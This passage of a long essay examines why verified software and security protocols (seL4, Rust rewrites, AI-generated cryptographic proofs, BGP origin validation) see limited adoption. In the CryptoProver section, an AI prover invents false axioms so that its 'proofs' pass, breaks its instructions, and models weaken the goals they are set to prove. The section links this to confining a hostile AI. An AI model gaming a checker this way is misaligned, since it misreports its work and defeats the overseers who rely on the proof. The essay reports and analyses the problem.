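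Simplicity makes the parts easier to write. Heiser reports that a second-year student wrote a fast LionsOS driver for one network controller in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. If nobody has written a driver for a device, the designer can run the unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine, though it runs somewhat slower and there is less reason to trust it.

Small modules should also take less effort to verify. Earlier research found that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If a system were split into ten equal modules, each would take a hundredth of the original effort, and all ten together would take a tenth. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, because the ten specifications would almost certainly be larger in total than the original one. His team expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027.

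Heiser considers the usability problem solved, now that LionsOS and a commercial system, Kry10, are ready for use. LionsOS runs the seL4 Foundation's website, and companies are putting it into products. But Heiser helped to create both seL4 and LionsOS, and he gives no figures for the number of new users. Usability is probably less of a barrier than it was, but it is too early to say whether this has attracted more buyers.

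LionsOS is also meant for *embedded* systems, the computers inside machines such as cars, medical devices and drones. Heiser and colleagues don't yet aim to support cloud servers or smartphones. The computers that hold the most capable AI models are servers, so LionsOS would not protect them even if it were widely adopted in embedded systems.

### What helped seL4 find users

June Andronick, who worked in the group that made seL4, offers a more hopeful account in *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)* (2019). She puts speed first. The group treated performance as equal in importance to correctness, and according to the seL4 Foundation, the original target was a kernel at most 10% slower than the fastest of its time. In 2009, Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for passing a message, about 9% more than the 206 for a hand-tuned competitor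 on the same hardware. They had not yet verified the code that achieved this speed, but it used only features of C that their verification method could handle.

Retrofitting also mattered because HACMS showed companies that they could move an existing vehicle to seL4 in stages. By working on real systems, the researchers learned what users still lacked. The group also released its code and proofs as open source. Andronick says this was critical because moving to seL4 means redesigning a system, and companies wanted to experiment before committing.

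Her main explanation is the way the group worked. A single team combined operating-system specialists with proof specialists, and researchers with engineers, on the same floor if possible. Anyone who wanted to change the code first discussed how it would affect the proofs. Automatic checks flagged any change that broke a proof, and the team accepted it only after someone repaired the proof.

Andronick describes a success as an insider, without comparing it to verified projects that did the same things and failed, so her account can't show which of these factors caused it. The close team may even help explain the slow uptake Heiser describes. If people learn to use seL4 by working next to its makers, companies elsewhere will struggle to learn it. Public money also helped. DARPA paid for HACMS and then gave small businesses grants to build on seL4.

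### What buyers told Galois

Most companies would have to pay for verification themselves, and Mike Dodds has heard many of them decide not to. He works for Galois, a research company that applies formal methods for clients and took part in HACMS. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, which began as part of a talk he gave in late 2024, draws on years of sales calls, most of which ended without a project. Dodds thinks the clients had limited budgets and usually chose other projects over verification after comparing them, not that they were ignorant or set in their ways. He points out that seL4 and other famous verified systems began as research projects, so they show that verification is possible but not that a company would have paid for it.

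Organisations hesitate to buy verified software partly because they see little benefit until the end of a typical project, after specialists have written definitions, proved lemmas and finally proved the main theorem. Dodds describes clients who ask what they would get for a given sum in a given number of months, and the answer is often some definitions. When he suggests four times as long and eight times as much money, most don't call back. Testing suits these clients much better because a few tests find a few bugs straight away, and more tests find more.

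He also found that many developers put almost no value on extra correctness. They already expect a certain number of bugs and have arranged their business to live with them. This was true even of companies whose products fly or drive. A colleague of his spoke to a leader at one maker of high-assurance systems, who saw no benefit in technology to make the product more correct. The company thought its product was already more secure and reliable than its competitors', and it neither won nor lost sales on those grounds. It did care about compliance testing, because it couldn't sell the product without it, and its engineers had to write millions of these tests by hand.

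A company that buys a proof may misunderstand what it has bought. For Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS LibCrypto, Galois wrote down 30 or 40 caveats about what its proofs meant. Dodds says caveats tend to get "smoothed off" as people pass the result up through a company. The engineers simplify them, the chief technology officer hears the result without them, and the publicity department announces that there are no bugs. Nobody has lied, but when a bad bug turns up three months later, the client feels cheated. Customers of libcrux, the partly verified cryptographic library, could have misunderstood its proofs in a similar way.

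Small differences in what a client wants can also change the price enormously. Galois proved that parts of AWS LibCrypto worked for certain fixed key sizes, then proved the same for keys of any size. The second proof looked almost identical but took nearly as much work again. Many clients have not yet taken cheaper precautions such as code review or decent tests, so Dodds can't honestly tell them that a proof is the best use of their money. Verification therefore makes sense mainly for a few critical components at rich, very cautious organisations that have already tried everything else.

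His account is based on his memory of one company's clients, and he gives no counts. But it draws on conversations with people who said no, who rarely appear in studies of verification.

### Interviews with people who do the proving

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 practitioners of deductive verification, the kind used for seL4, for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*. They had approached 56 people, and the 30 they interviewed came from 17 institutions and spoke for about an hour each. They left one interview out of the analysis because the person had too little experience. Only nine of the 30 worked in industry, although 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects.

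The interviewers asked open questions, sorted the answers into themes and counted how many people raised each one.

| Point raised | Interviewees, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| How critical the software is decides whether verification is useful | 22 |
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| It is hard to communicate with people who aren't experts | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain as the code changes | 12 |
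| Verification needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
| Costs and benefits are a barrier to adoption | 10 |

These figures aren't votes. The 19 people who didn't raise costs and benefits as a barrier may well agree that they are one.

The interviews support Dodds on several points. Fifteen people had trouble explaining their work to outsiders, which is how caveats get lost. Twelve described finding bugs as a success, and a client can see that benefit before the main theorem is finished. Thirteen recommended combining proofs with other methods such as testing, or had done so themselves. Interviewees also described the work of keeping a proof valid while programmers keep changing the code, which Dodds hardly mentions. Brugger and colleagues found that because of this problem, their interviewees preferred to verify code that had stopped changing, but commercial software rarely does.

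More than half of the 30 interviewees help to develop the verification tools they use, and Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that these interviewees may be too optimistic as a result. A more serious problem for understanding buyers is that the study recruited people for their experience of verification, which excluded managers who looked at the price and bought a testing tool instead.

### If proofs became cheap

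Nearly all of this evidence comes from a time when people wrote proofs largely by hand. In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification mainstream (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). He started from the 20 person-years for seL4, or half a person-day per line of code by his calculation. Using the 11 person-years for the seL4-specific proof would roughly halve that figure, but the effort would still be far too much for ordinary software. However, AI systems had become fairly good at writing proofs, and Kleppmann expected them to need no expert guidance within a few years.

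He gives a simple economic reason why firms had not bothered. For most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bear much of the cost. Suppose a proof would prevent harm worth H, the developer would bear a share e of that harm, and the proof costs C. Users and developer together gain if H > C, but the developer gains only if

e × H > C.

If H is $10 million and e is 10%, both invented values, the proof saves the developer $1 million. The developer would therefore pay $300,000 for it, but not $3 million, which is roughly the price of the seL4 proof. If many programs are in this position, a tenfold fall in price could greatly increase demand.

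The developers Dodds describes, by contrast, think extra correctness is worth almost nothing to them, so e × H is close to zero and even a very cheap proof isn't worth fitting into their work. Making proofs cheaper doesn't change e, but a law that made developers pay for their users' losses would.

Kleppmann has an answer to this, because he expects AI to raise the benefit of proofs as well as lower their cost. Somebody has to check AI-written code, and he would rather have a proof than a human review. A proof that replaced review would save the developer time and staff, which Dodds's clients value. This seems to me the strongest part of Kleppmann's case. Dodds is more cautious about dropping other methods, because code review has benefits besides catching bugs and certification rules often require particular kinds of tests.

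Proofs that took less time and money would deal with several of Dodds's other obstacles. If an AI can finish a proof in days, the client no longer has to wait months for the main theorem, and it matters much less that one version of a theorem takes twice as much work as another. A small budget would be enough for a complete result about a small component. AI could also help with maintenance by repairing proofs when the code changes. Eight of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed looked forward to AI for writing specifications and proofs.

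The compliance problem would remain. A company that must submit millions of tests to sell its product gains nothing from a proof if the auditor won't accept it in place of the tests. An AI could write better tests, which the company would probably welcome, but the software would still be unverified.

Misunderstandings about what a proof covers could become more common. Kleppmann accepts that writing the right specification will be the hard part. He thinks AI could help by translating between formal language and English, and that the risk of losing subtleties is manageable. But a careful specialist at Galois could go through 40 caveats with Amazon's engineers. If thousands of companies generate proofs without a specialist, many will have nobody who knows what the theorem leaves out.

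seL4 offers a partial test of what happens when the price falls to zero. Anyone can download the kernel and its proofs without paying for any of those 20 person-years, and yet it had not spread widely by 2025. For a company thinking of adopting it, the cost lay in the missing drivers and services, the scarce expertise and the redesign of its own system. It isn't a perfect test of Kleppmann's prediction, which is mainly about companies proving their own new code, without having to rebuild anything around somebody else's kernel.

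A confined AI could still write many of the missing parts, such as drivers, file systems and network software for LionsOS, and prove them correct if people supplied the specifications. That would make seL4 much cheaper to use. Each company would still have to decide that the redesign was worth the disruption, and might not have outside funding like the DARPA money that paid for Boeing's.

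## Replacing old systems, or proving the code already in use

Owners of old software who have no sponsor like DARPA can get stronger guarantees by replacing the program with a safer one or by *verification in place*, which means proving properties of the code they already run without changing it. AI has made both approaches much cheaper since 2025.

### Why old software stays in use

Most rewrites used to be too expensive. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines of old code, or $1,000 per line. Even if rewriting were free, the owner would face other problems.

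Nobody knows everything an old program does. Dan Wallach, who manages a DARPA programme on automatic translation, gives the example of a tiny C program that greets the user by the name typed after the command. If the user types no name, the program can crash. A mechanical translation would crash too, while a programmer rewriting it by hand might greet an empty name instead. The handwritten version is clearly better here, but in a large system another program may depend on an oddity like this. Often there is no document to consult, because, in Wallach's words, "the code is the spec".

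In 2026, the team behind Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, moved it from the language Zig to Rust, and the new version crashed on UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes. Such text is malformed because UTF-16 stores characters in pairs of bytes. The old version had ignored the leftover byte, and the team changed the new one to do the same, as Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

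Other programs also rely on the old program's interface. A C library fixes the names of its functions and the layout of the data they exchange, and every program that calls the library depends on both. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) found that translating C into safe Rust usually produces an incompatible interface. Wrappers can restore the old interface, but they often need the same unchecked memory operations that the translation was supposed to remove.

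In regulated industries, the tools used to build a product may need approval as well as the product itself. Vendors already sell Rust compilers that meet the car industry's safety standard, but Wallach lists only plans for aircraft, trains and spacecraft. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), warns that many maintainers of old libraries don't know Rust well enough to take over a translation. It adds that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because its operators worry about compatibility or are afraid to disturb a stable system. Their caution is reasonable, because they have learned to live with the old program's bugs and a replacement would bring unfamiliar ones.

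### The Great Refactor

Rust is the usual replacement for C because its compiler rejects code that could misuse memory, unless the programmer marks it "unsafe". IFP wants a new nonprofit to use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source software into Rust before 2030. The nonprofit would start with widely used libraries that have good tests but few maintainers, such as those that read file formats or handle network traffic. The budget is about $100 million over five years. That is about $1 per line, a thousandth of the estimate Wallach cites.

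IFP expects the project to save about $2 billion, and its assumptions allow a rough check. IFP assumes that an exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average and that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, so the expected cost is $24,000 per vulnerability. Fixing one costs another $3,000. If 70% of vulnerabilities come from memory errors, the project saves an average of 0.7 × $27,000 = $18,900 per vulnerability in the old code. To save $2 billion, the project would need to find about 106,000 vulnerabilities in the 100 million lines, or roughly one per thousand lines.

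None of these assumptions covers how many users install the new versions. If only 30% did, and the savings fell in proportion, the project would save $600 million, still six times its cost. It could therefore be worthwhile even with poor uptake, but most of the benefit depends on people the nonprofit doesn't control.

IFP acknowledges that the adoption of updates is a bottleneck the proposal doesn't directly solve. To help, the nonprofit would involve maintainers from the start, build migration tools and lobby the people who put together Linux distributions. Lobbying is probably the most efficient of these, since a distribution that switches to a new library can deliver it to all its users through ordinary updates. IFP also expects attackers to shift to other methods, such as deceiving staff.

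### Automatic translation from C

Wallach's programme at DARPA is called TRACTOR, for Translating All C to Rust. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page, the programme aims to produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. Six teams began work in June 2025. In his 2026 talk, Wallach said it was too early to tell which team was winning.

Arvinte and Cornelius, who work on Intel's entry, published results in August 2026. Their tool, IDEAS, translates C into Rust one function or data structure at a time, starting with those the others depend on. A language model writes the Rust, but ordinary software chooses what to translate next and rejects any translation that contains unsafe code. They tried it on 80 small C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, which the evaluators had picked for their awkward use of memory. When the tool could run the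 tests during translation and retry after a failure, 75 of the 80 translations passed all their tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 70 did with GPT-5.4. Without that feedback, the totals were 73 and 63.

They also translated a command-line program of about 112,000 lines of C, built on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. This time they withheld the program's tests. The tool translated about 4,600 pieces at an average cost of 55 cents each, or about $2,500 in total. The result compiled without any unsafe code, but it didn't work. The help command ran, but others, including one that shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately.

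One cause was a comparison that checked whether two objects were stored at the same address instead of comparing their contents. The tool had also left several functions unfinished. A developer working with an AI assistant spent eight hours and $6.50 on repairs. Afterwards, the command that had crashed gave exactly the right output on Git's own code, and an official benchmark ran without crashing. The repairs were cheap, but these results are far from showing that the whole translation matches the original.

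Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, a page about another TRACTOR project, warns that rewriting with AI alone leads to compiler errors and hallucinations. Intel's evidence suggests that compiler errors are now a minor problem, since no piece of libgit2 failed to compile more than four times in a row. Proving to the owners that the new program does the same job is much harder. Wallach says that TRACTOR must ultimately convince a team, with evidence, to abandon its old C code, which often lacks good tests.

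AI can supply some of that evidence. Arvinte and Cornelius had an agent write tests for 68 of the small C libraries by experimenting with the original code. The tests exercised 88% of the code's branches on average, cost about $13 per library, and guided translation as effectively as expert-written tests had. But tests made this way record what the old program does, including unwanted behaviour.

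### How Bun moved to Rust

The Bun port is the best-documented case of AI replacing a large program. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had spent years fixing memory leaks and crashes one by one. Sumner thought that rewriting it by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could do nothing else, so the team would never have tried.

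Sumner first spent about three hours with Anthropic's model Claude writing a guide to how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. After a trial on three files, he had as many as 64 copies of Claude work on all 1,448 files. Two other copies reviewed each change. They were told to assume it was wrong and couldn't see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Sumner watched for most of the 11 days and, when something went wrong, changed the copies' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line.

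Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company had not yet released. He had resources few others had, and a reason to present the result well. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds that anyone repeating the port would need an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

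Bun's test suite made more than a million checks on each platform, and it didn't depend on the old code's language because the team had written it in TypeScript. Sumner says he didn't skip or delete any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a complaint that the team changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass, which could be true without contradicting Sumner's statement.

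The new code passed every test by May 14. Anthropic put it into its programming tool Claude Code on June 17. In July, Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, also adopted a pre-release build because it passed tests that the old Bun had failed.

Everyone else waited longer. Sumner had announced the stable release for July 7, but Bun (2026) dates it to August 20, fourteen weeks after the tests first passed. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complained of broken promises, the longest gap between stable releases since 2022, and more than 5,000 proposed changes awaiting a decision. The port probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because the same release also added many features and fixed over 2,900 issues.

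By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, the old code had a check that also added a file to a list. In Rust, the equivalent check is left out of the version that users install, so the file was no longer added there, even though everything worked in the developers' own test builds. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports that an update on October 10 fixed 166 more issues, but we can't tell from that total how many the port had caused.

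Bun's users had very little to do, because the new version kept the old commands and they could upgrade as usual. Users of Claude Code got it without choosing it. As with NIO's cars, one organisation controlled the product and could carry out its own decision. For a translated libgit2, the maintainers of every project that builds on it would have to agree to the change, unless wrappers let those projects use the new version without modification.

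### Memory safety is a weaker guarantee

None of the Great Refactor, TRACTOR and the Bun port produces verified software in the sense used so far. A memory-safe program may still compute the wrong answer. The seL4 team proved functional correctness, which also requires the answer to be right.

The libgit2 translation shows the difference, because the compiler accepted all of it and the program still crashed on an ordinary command. Wallach cites an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, when a Rust program tried to use a missing value and halted. He also points out that an attacker can send commands to a database through a program that mishandles its input, even if the program has no memory errors.

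Bun does not yet have the weaker guarantee in full. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI produced in May, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that about 4,000 would remain after a clean-up, many of them at the boundary with the C and C++ libraries that Bun still uses.

### Proving a library that Signal uses

Verifying a program already in use leaves its interface, users and odd behaviour unchanged. One example is curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal relies on. Its verifiers had already proved it correct in what they describe as a focused effort by three people over five months. In August 2026, Sun, Fong and colleagues reported in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* that their AI system, CryptoProver, had constructed a new proof in 11.4 hours for $466.99, without changing any of the code that runs.

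The 11.4 hours don't include a lot of preparation. Sun and colleagues gave CryptoProver the contracts of the library's public functions, which state what must be true when each function is called and what will be true when it returns. They also supplied a trusted library of definitions and arithmetic facts, including 48 axioms, and specified the order in which to work through the modules. CryptoProver had to work out the intermediate claims and prove everything. The five months are calendar time, not hours worked. The AI clearly saved a great deal of labour, but nobody has measured how much.

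A second library, the RustCrypto project's version of the encryption method ChaCha20, is a cleaner test because nobody had verified it before. Sun and colleagues wrote the specification from the published standard, and CryptoProver then found the proof in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors, so it doesn't apply to the code running on a machine that uses one of those.

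An early version of CryptoProver reported proving 97.1% of what it had to prove about curve25519-dalek. Sun and colleagues audited the result and found 11 "proofs" that rested on axioms the AI had invented. The checker accepts axioms without proof, so an AI that is allowed to add them can prove anything. Ten of the 11 relied on axioms that were false for some inputs. One such axiom stated, in effect, that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs passed the check on their own module but broke other modules.

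The AI had instructions not to do either. In 451 rounds of work, the only rule it never broke was the one a program enforced, a ban on changing the specification. The final system enforces eight such rules automatically. It also starts each task in a fresh session, because the invented axioms had come from very long sessions. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

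This also matters for confinement, because the argument for trusting a proof from a hostile AI depends on people having fixed the axioms and the theorem beforehand. That is simple when the theorem is a single line of set theory. In a software project, the definitions, axioms and contracts are spread over many files that the AI is editing, so something besides the proof checker has to protect them. Sun and colleagues admit that their eight rules block only the kinds of cheating they thought of.

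Like the seL4 proofs, the result doesn't rule out leaks through timing, and it doesn't show that the cryptography itself is secure.

### Microsoft's cryptographic library

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) worked on SymCrypt, which is more widely used. It is the main cryptographic library of Windows, and Microsoft is gradually moving it from C to Rust. Their draft report from September 2026 describes proofs for about 16,700 lines of Rust.

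Their tools translate the Rust code into mathematical functions in the proof assistant Lean. People and AI agents transcribe the published standard for each algorithm into Lean, line by line where possible, so that a reviewer can compare the two texts. AI agents then prove that the functions match the standard. Users must still trust the Rust compiler, the translation tools, the transcribed standards and the descriptions of special processor instructions, but not the agents. Ho and colleagues also found that models still attempt illegitimate shortcuts by weakening the goal or assuming too much, so people must review what each theorem states.

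Less than half of the 16,700 verified lines are code already in use. About 7,400 are experimental code that Microsoft doesn't distribute with SymCrypt, and another 2,000 only model processor instructions for the proof. The remaining 7,300 or so implement SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data; ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys that should resist quantum computers; and the AES encryption standard, though some of the AES code is also experimental.

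The proofs revealed a serious bug in the SHA-3 code, introduced while porting it from C. Programs can request its output in several instalments, and the code produces bytes in groups of eight. If one request stopped in the middle of a group, the next should have finished that group and continued. Instead, the code went back to the beginning of the output and overwrote what it had just written. A single request for all the output would never trigger the bug, but ML-KEM makes repeated requests. The proof failed at exactly this point, and the AI agent drafted a bug report with a one-line fix.

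A second bug was in code for FrodoKEM, another key-exchange method, which SymCrypt doesn't distribute. A function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. It combines all the differences into one number d, subtracts 1, and shifts the result 8 places to the right, which divides it by 256 and drops the remainder. If d is 65,281, then (65,281 − 1) / 256 = 255, so the function reports that two different lists are equal. Because d fits in 16 bits, a shift of 16 places would have correctly given 0 for any lists that differ, but the code is memory-safe with either shift.

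Testing and auditing can catch such faults too. The SymCrypt team had found the SHA-3 bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations, and an outside audit had found a third, minor bug in ML-KEM. Unlike testing and auditing, the proofs also rule out other departures from the standard, as long as their assumptions hold.

Ho and colleagues estimate that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust, compared with $350 for seL4, though their figure excludes human review and the years they spent on the tools. A part of ML-KEM that first took them six months would now be a small job. They can formalise, write and verify an entire new algorithm with about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review.

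### Toolchains, linking and certification

The proofs left the deployed code largely unchanged, but adding Rust to SymCrypt was still awkward. The build process needs a second compiler, and some old platforms that SymCrypt must support have no Rust compiler. Rust also works best when compiling for one type of processor, while SymCrypt ships the same file for very new and very old machines.

Linking, the step that joins a program to the libraries it uses, makes updates harder in Rust than in C. Many programs can share one copy of a C library, so replacing that copy fixes them all. Rust normally builds the library into each program, so if the library has a security flaw, someone must rebuild and redistribute every program that uses it.

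Switching to Rust also conflicts with certification. US federal agencies may buy only cryptography that has passed tests under the government's FIPS standard, and Ho and colleagues note that the standard assumes a shared library with a stable, C-like interface. They wrote a tool that turns verified Rust back into C as one way around these problems. The SymCrypt team has decided to ship compiled Rust inside its existing library, keeping the certification but losing some speed.

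SymCrypt's engineers at least kept code that people had written and could maintain. Earlier verified libraries, such as HACL*, generate their C code from programs written in special languages, and Ho and colleagues report that product teams distrust the generated code because they doubt they could maintain it.

### What a proof changes when the code stays the same

Verifying code already in use avoids most of the obstacles to replacing it. Nobody has to learn a new system, rewrite an interface or risk a migration. If a program already runs on 90% of the relevant machines, a proof about the current version applies to those that run that version and meet the proof's assumptions.

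But a proof doesn't alter a program's behaviour. If curve25519-dalek was correct before CryptoProver started, Signal's users were no safer after it finished, though they had a better reason to trust the library. If the library's maintainers keep the proof up to date, it can also stop them from introducing bugs in later versions. Proofs can also make it safe to simplify code. Ho and colleagues removed some calculations from ML-KEM after proving them unnecessary.

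If the proof attempt finds a defect, someone has to ship a fix, and even a one-line repair like the one to SHA-3 helps only the machines that install it. This is the bottleneck that IFP describes, although installing an ordinary security update is much easier for users than moving to a different library. The bottleneck is hardest to overcome for equipment that nobody updates, where the only result may be that the owners, and perhaps attackers, learn of a flaw that will stay there.

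The approach also requires a specification to prove the code against. Cryptography is unusual in having standards that describe each algorithm in detail. Most old software has no specification other than its code, so people would first have to decide what it ought to do, which is the same work that a careful replacement requires. At $3 per line, proving 30 million lines of an operating system would cost $90 million, which a government could easily afford. But that price comes from well-specified Rust, and mainstream operating systems are mostly written in C. The tools used for SymCrypt also can't yet handle programs that do several things at once, as every operating system does.

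Finally, proving that code implements its design correctly doesn't fix flaws in the design. For example, if an operating system's drivers run inside the kernel, a bug in one unproved driver can still compromise the rest of the system. Fixing such a design means replacing the system, and if the design is a communication protocol, the people at the other end have to change their systems too.

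## Protocols that work only when many adopt them

Much verified software protects whoever installs it, even if nobody else does. But a protocol, a set of rules computers use to exchange messages, works only if both ends follow it. The first organisation to sign its messages gains nothing until somebody else checks the signatures.

Engineers finished designing several internet security protocols years ago, but limited adoption still holds them back. Not all of these protocols are formally verified, but the argument here doesn't depend on that. If a confined AI delivered a perfectly verified protocol, people would still have to adopt it.

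### When it pays to join

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model adoption as a comparison of costs and benefits. Each user's benefit from adopting a protocol depends on which other users have adopted it. Users can join at any time, so each waits until the benefit exceeds the cost. The protocol spreads only if users can join in an order where each one's benefit exceeds the cost as soon as they join. Often no such order exists because the first adopter would lose, so nobody adopts, even though a whole group would be better off if all its members did.

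A simple version with invented numbers shows how large the obstacle can be. Suppose an adopter gains 10x + s, where x is the share of users who have already adopted and s is the benefit of adopting alone, and pays c. Adoption pays when x is above

x* = (c − s)/10.

This threshold is the *critical mass*. With c = 4 and s = 0, it is 40%. At 35%, a newcomer would gain 3.5 at a cost of 4, so adoption stops, even though everyone would be 6 better off if all joined. If adopting alone brings a benefit of 1, the critical mass falls to 30%. If a subsidy also lowers the cost to 2, it falls to 10%.

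If the benefit is 10x, each new adopter adds the same amount. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve on which early adopters add far more than later ones, so that the benefit is ln(1 + Qx). If Q is set so that full adoption is still worth 10, a cost of 4 gives a critical mass of only 0.24%. Now suppose a message passes through four other networks and the protocol protects it only if all four have adopted. If adopters are scattered at random, the benefit is 10x⁴ and the critical mass is about 80%. The costs are the same in all three cases, so the differences in critical mass come from the shape of the curve, which depends largely on the protocol's design.

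Protocols that prove who sent a message have an extra difficulty. In Ozment and Schechter's example, Bob receives an unsigned e-mail that claims to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, the e-mail is a forgery, but if she has never adopted signing, it may be genuine. Unless Bob can find out whether Alice signs her mail, he must either accept unsigned mail, which defeats the purpose of signatures, or reject it and lose genuine mail from everyone who hasn't adopted signing.

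In the simple model, let k be the value of hearing from everybody. Bob then loses k(1 − x) by rejecting unsigned mail, and the critical mass becomes (c + k − s)/(10 + k). With c = 4 and s = 0, raising k from 0 to 10 raises the critical mass from 40% to 70%. Bob avoids this loss if he can reliably look up whether Alice signs her mail.

### Six remedies

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get adoption past the threshold.

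| Remedy | Effect in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Penalties make adopting worthwhile even for the first user | None; they consider it unworkable for the internet |
| Partial mandate | Forces enough users to join to reach x* | Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure web protocol |
| Bundling | Raises s by adding something useful to early adopters | Records that reduce forged e-mail, offered along with secure domain names |
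| Adoption inside one organisation | Makes x nearly 100% among the people who matter | Companies bought fax machines to connect their own offices |
| Coordination | A group joins together and passes x* at once | A technology consortium of financial firms |
| Subsidy | Lowers c | The US government paid for free software for secure domain names |

SSH, the remote-login protocol, spread through adoption inside organisations and didn't need the whole internet to switch at the same time. People mostly log in to their own employer's machines, so a company that switched got nearly the full benefit immediately. The new command also worked much like the old one, which made switching easier.

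The card companies' mandate achieved less. Shops and banks adopted HTTPS, but in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for secure websites, compared with 40 million .com domains. HTTPS has since become normal across the web, so a protocol that stalls at around 1% adoption can still spread.

A confined AI that wrote free, verified software for a protocol would in effect subsidize adoption. In the simple model, this could greatly reduce the critical mass, but if s = 0, the first adopter still loses unless the cost falls to zero.

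### Checking who may announce an address

Internet routing offers a direct comparison between a security protocol that spread and one that hardly did. The *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) counts about 78,000 separately run networks on the internet. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and through which other networks. BGP itself has no way to check these announcements, so a network can announce a block that belongs to someone else, by mistake or on purpose, and attract the traffic meant for the owner.

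*Origin validation* is the protocol that spread. It relies on a system of signed records called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a record that names the network allowed to announce it. Other networks download these records and reject announcements that contradict them.

NIST's *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI* lists three possible results of a check: valid, invalid and not found. "Not found" solves Bob's problem, because other networks can still accept an announcement when the block has no record. They can therefore reject forgeries aimed at holders who have published records without losing contact with holders who haven't.

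Origin validation is also easy to deploy. The records travel separately from BGP, so BGP's message format doesn't have to change, and routers don't have to do any cryptography while they exchange routes.

*RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that in May 2024, records for the first time covered a majority of routes for IPv4, the older and more common kind of internet address. They probably covered a larger share of traffic, which Job Snijders (2024), a routing specialist, put at 70%. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 37.7% not found and 2.0% invalid in February 2026. By July 26, records covered 65.6% of IPv4 address blocks and 73.5% of blocks for the newer IPv6, according to figures from the network operator Hurricane Electric cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI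 Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right* (2026).

Much of the latest growth came from China. Early in 2026, a report from a regional operators' conference, *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (2026), called the country's low adoption a "critical gap". Between April and July, China's national internet registry raised the share of Chinese routes with a record from 4% to 81%, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. A single record for China Mobile's main network grew from 69 entries to 19,975.

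Publishing records helps only if other networks check them. Ipregistry cites measurements in which 12.3% of networks had full protection from origin validation and 36.2% did no checking. Yet Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many of the major networks reject them. A large network that filters bad announcements also protects the smaller ones behind it, an effect the simple model leaves out by treating all adopters alike.

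Adoption carries some risk too. Kentik reports that North Korea caused a national outage by misconfiguring the record for its own four blocks of addresses. Networks also seldom suffer for the routing accidents they cause. According to *Background to routing security and why it is so hard*, a slide deck from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, people tend to blame the difficulty of routing, so the network's reputation survives.

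### Signing the whole path

Origin validation checks which network announced a block of addresses but not the path the announcement took. According to LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, an attacker can exploit this by announcing a path that ends at the rightful network, as though it had learned the route from there. The origin is correct, so other networks accept the announcement as valid and may send their traffic through the attacker.

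BGPsec is designed to prevent this. Each network signs the announcement before passing it on, and the recipient can check that every network on the path sent it. But a route counts as secure only if every network on the path has adopted BGPsec, so its benefit resembles 10x⁴ more than 10x. If half of all networks adopted at random, only one in sixteen paths through four networks would be fully signed. This is like Varian's weakest-link case, except that each path has its own weakest link.

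APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025) lists what a network would need to use the protocol: certificates for its routers, software that fetches and checks other networks' certificates, and routers that can use them. Two of the three maintained programs for checking certificates supported BGPsec, but support in commercial routers was a bigger problem. RouterJockey's *ARIN CHI-NOG 13 State of Routing Security*, a network engineer's account from 2026, says that "Nobody deployed BGPSec" and that Cisco, a leading maker of routers, never built it into its main products.

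### What BGPsec would achieve if some networks adopted it

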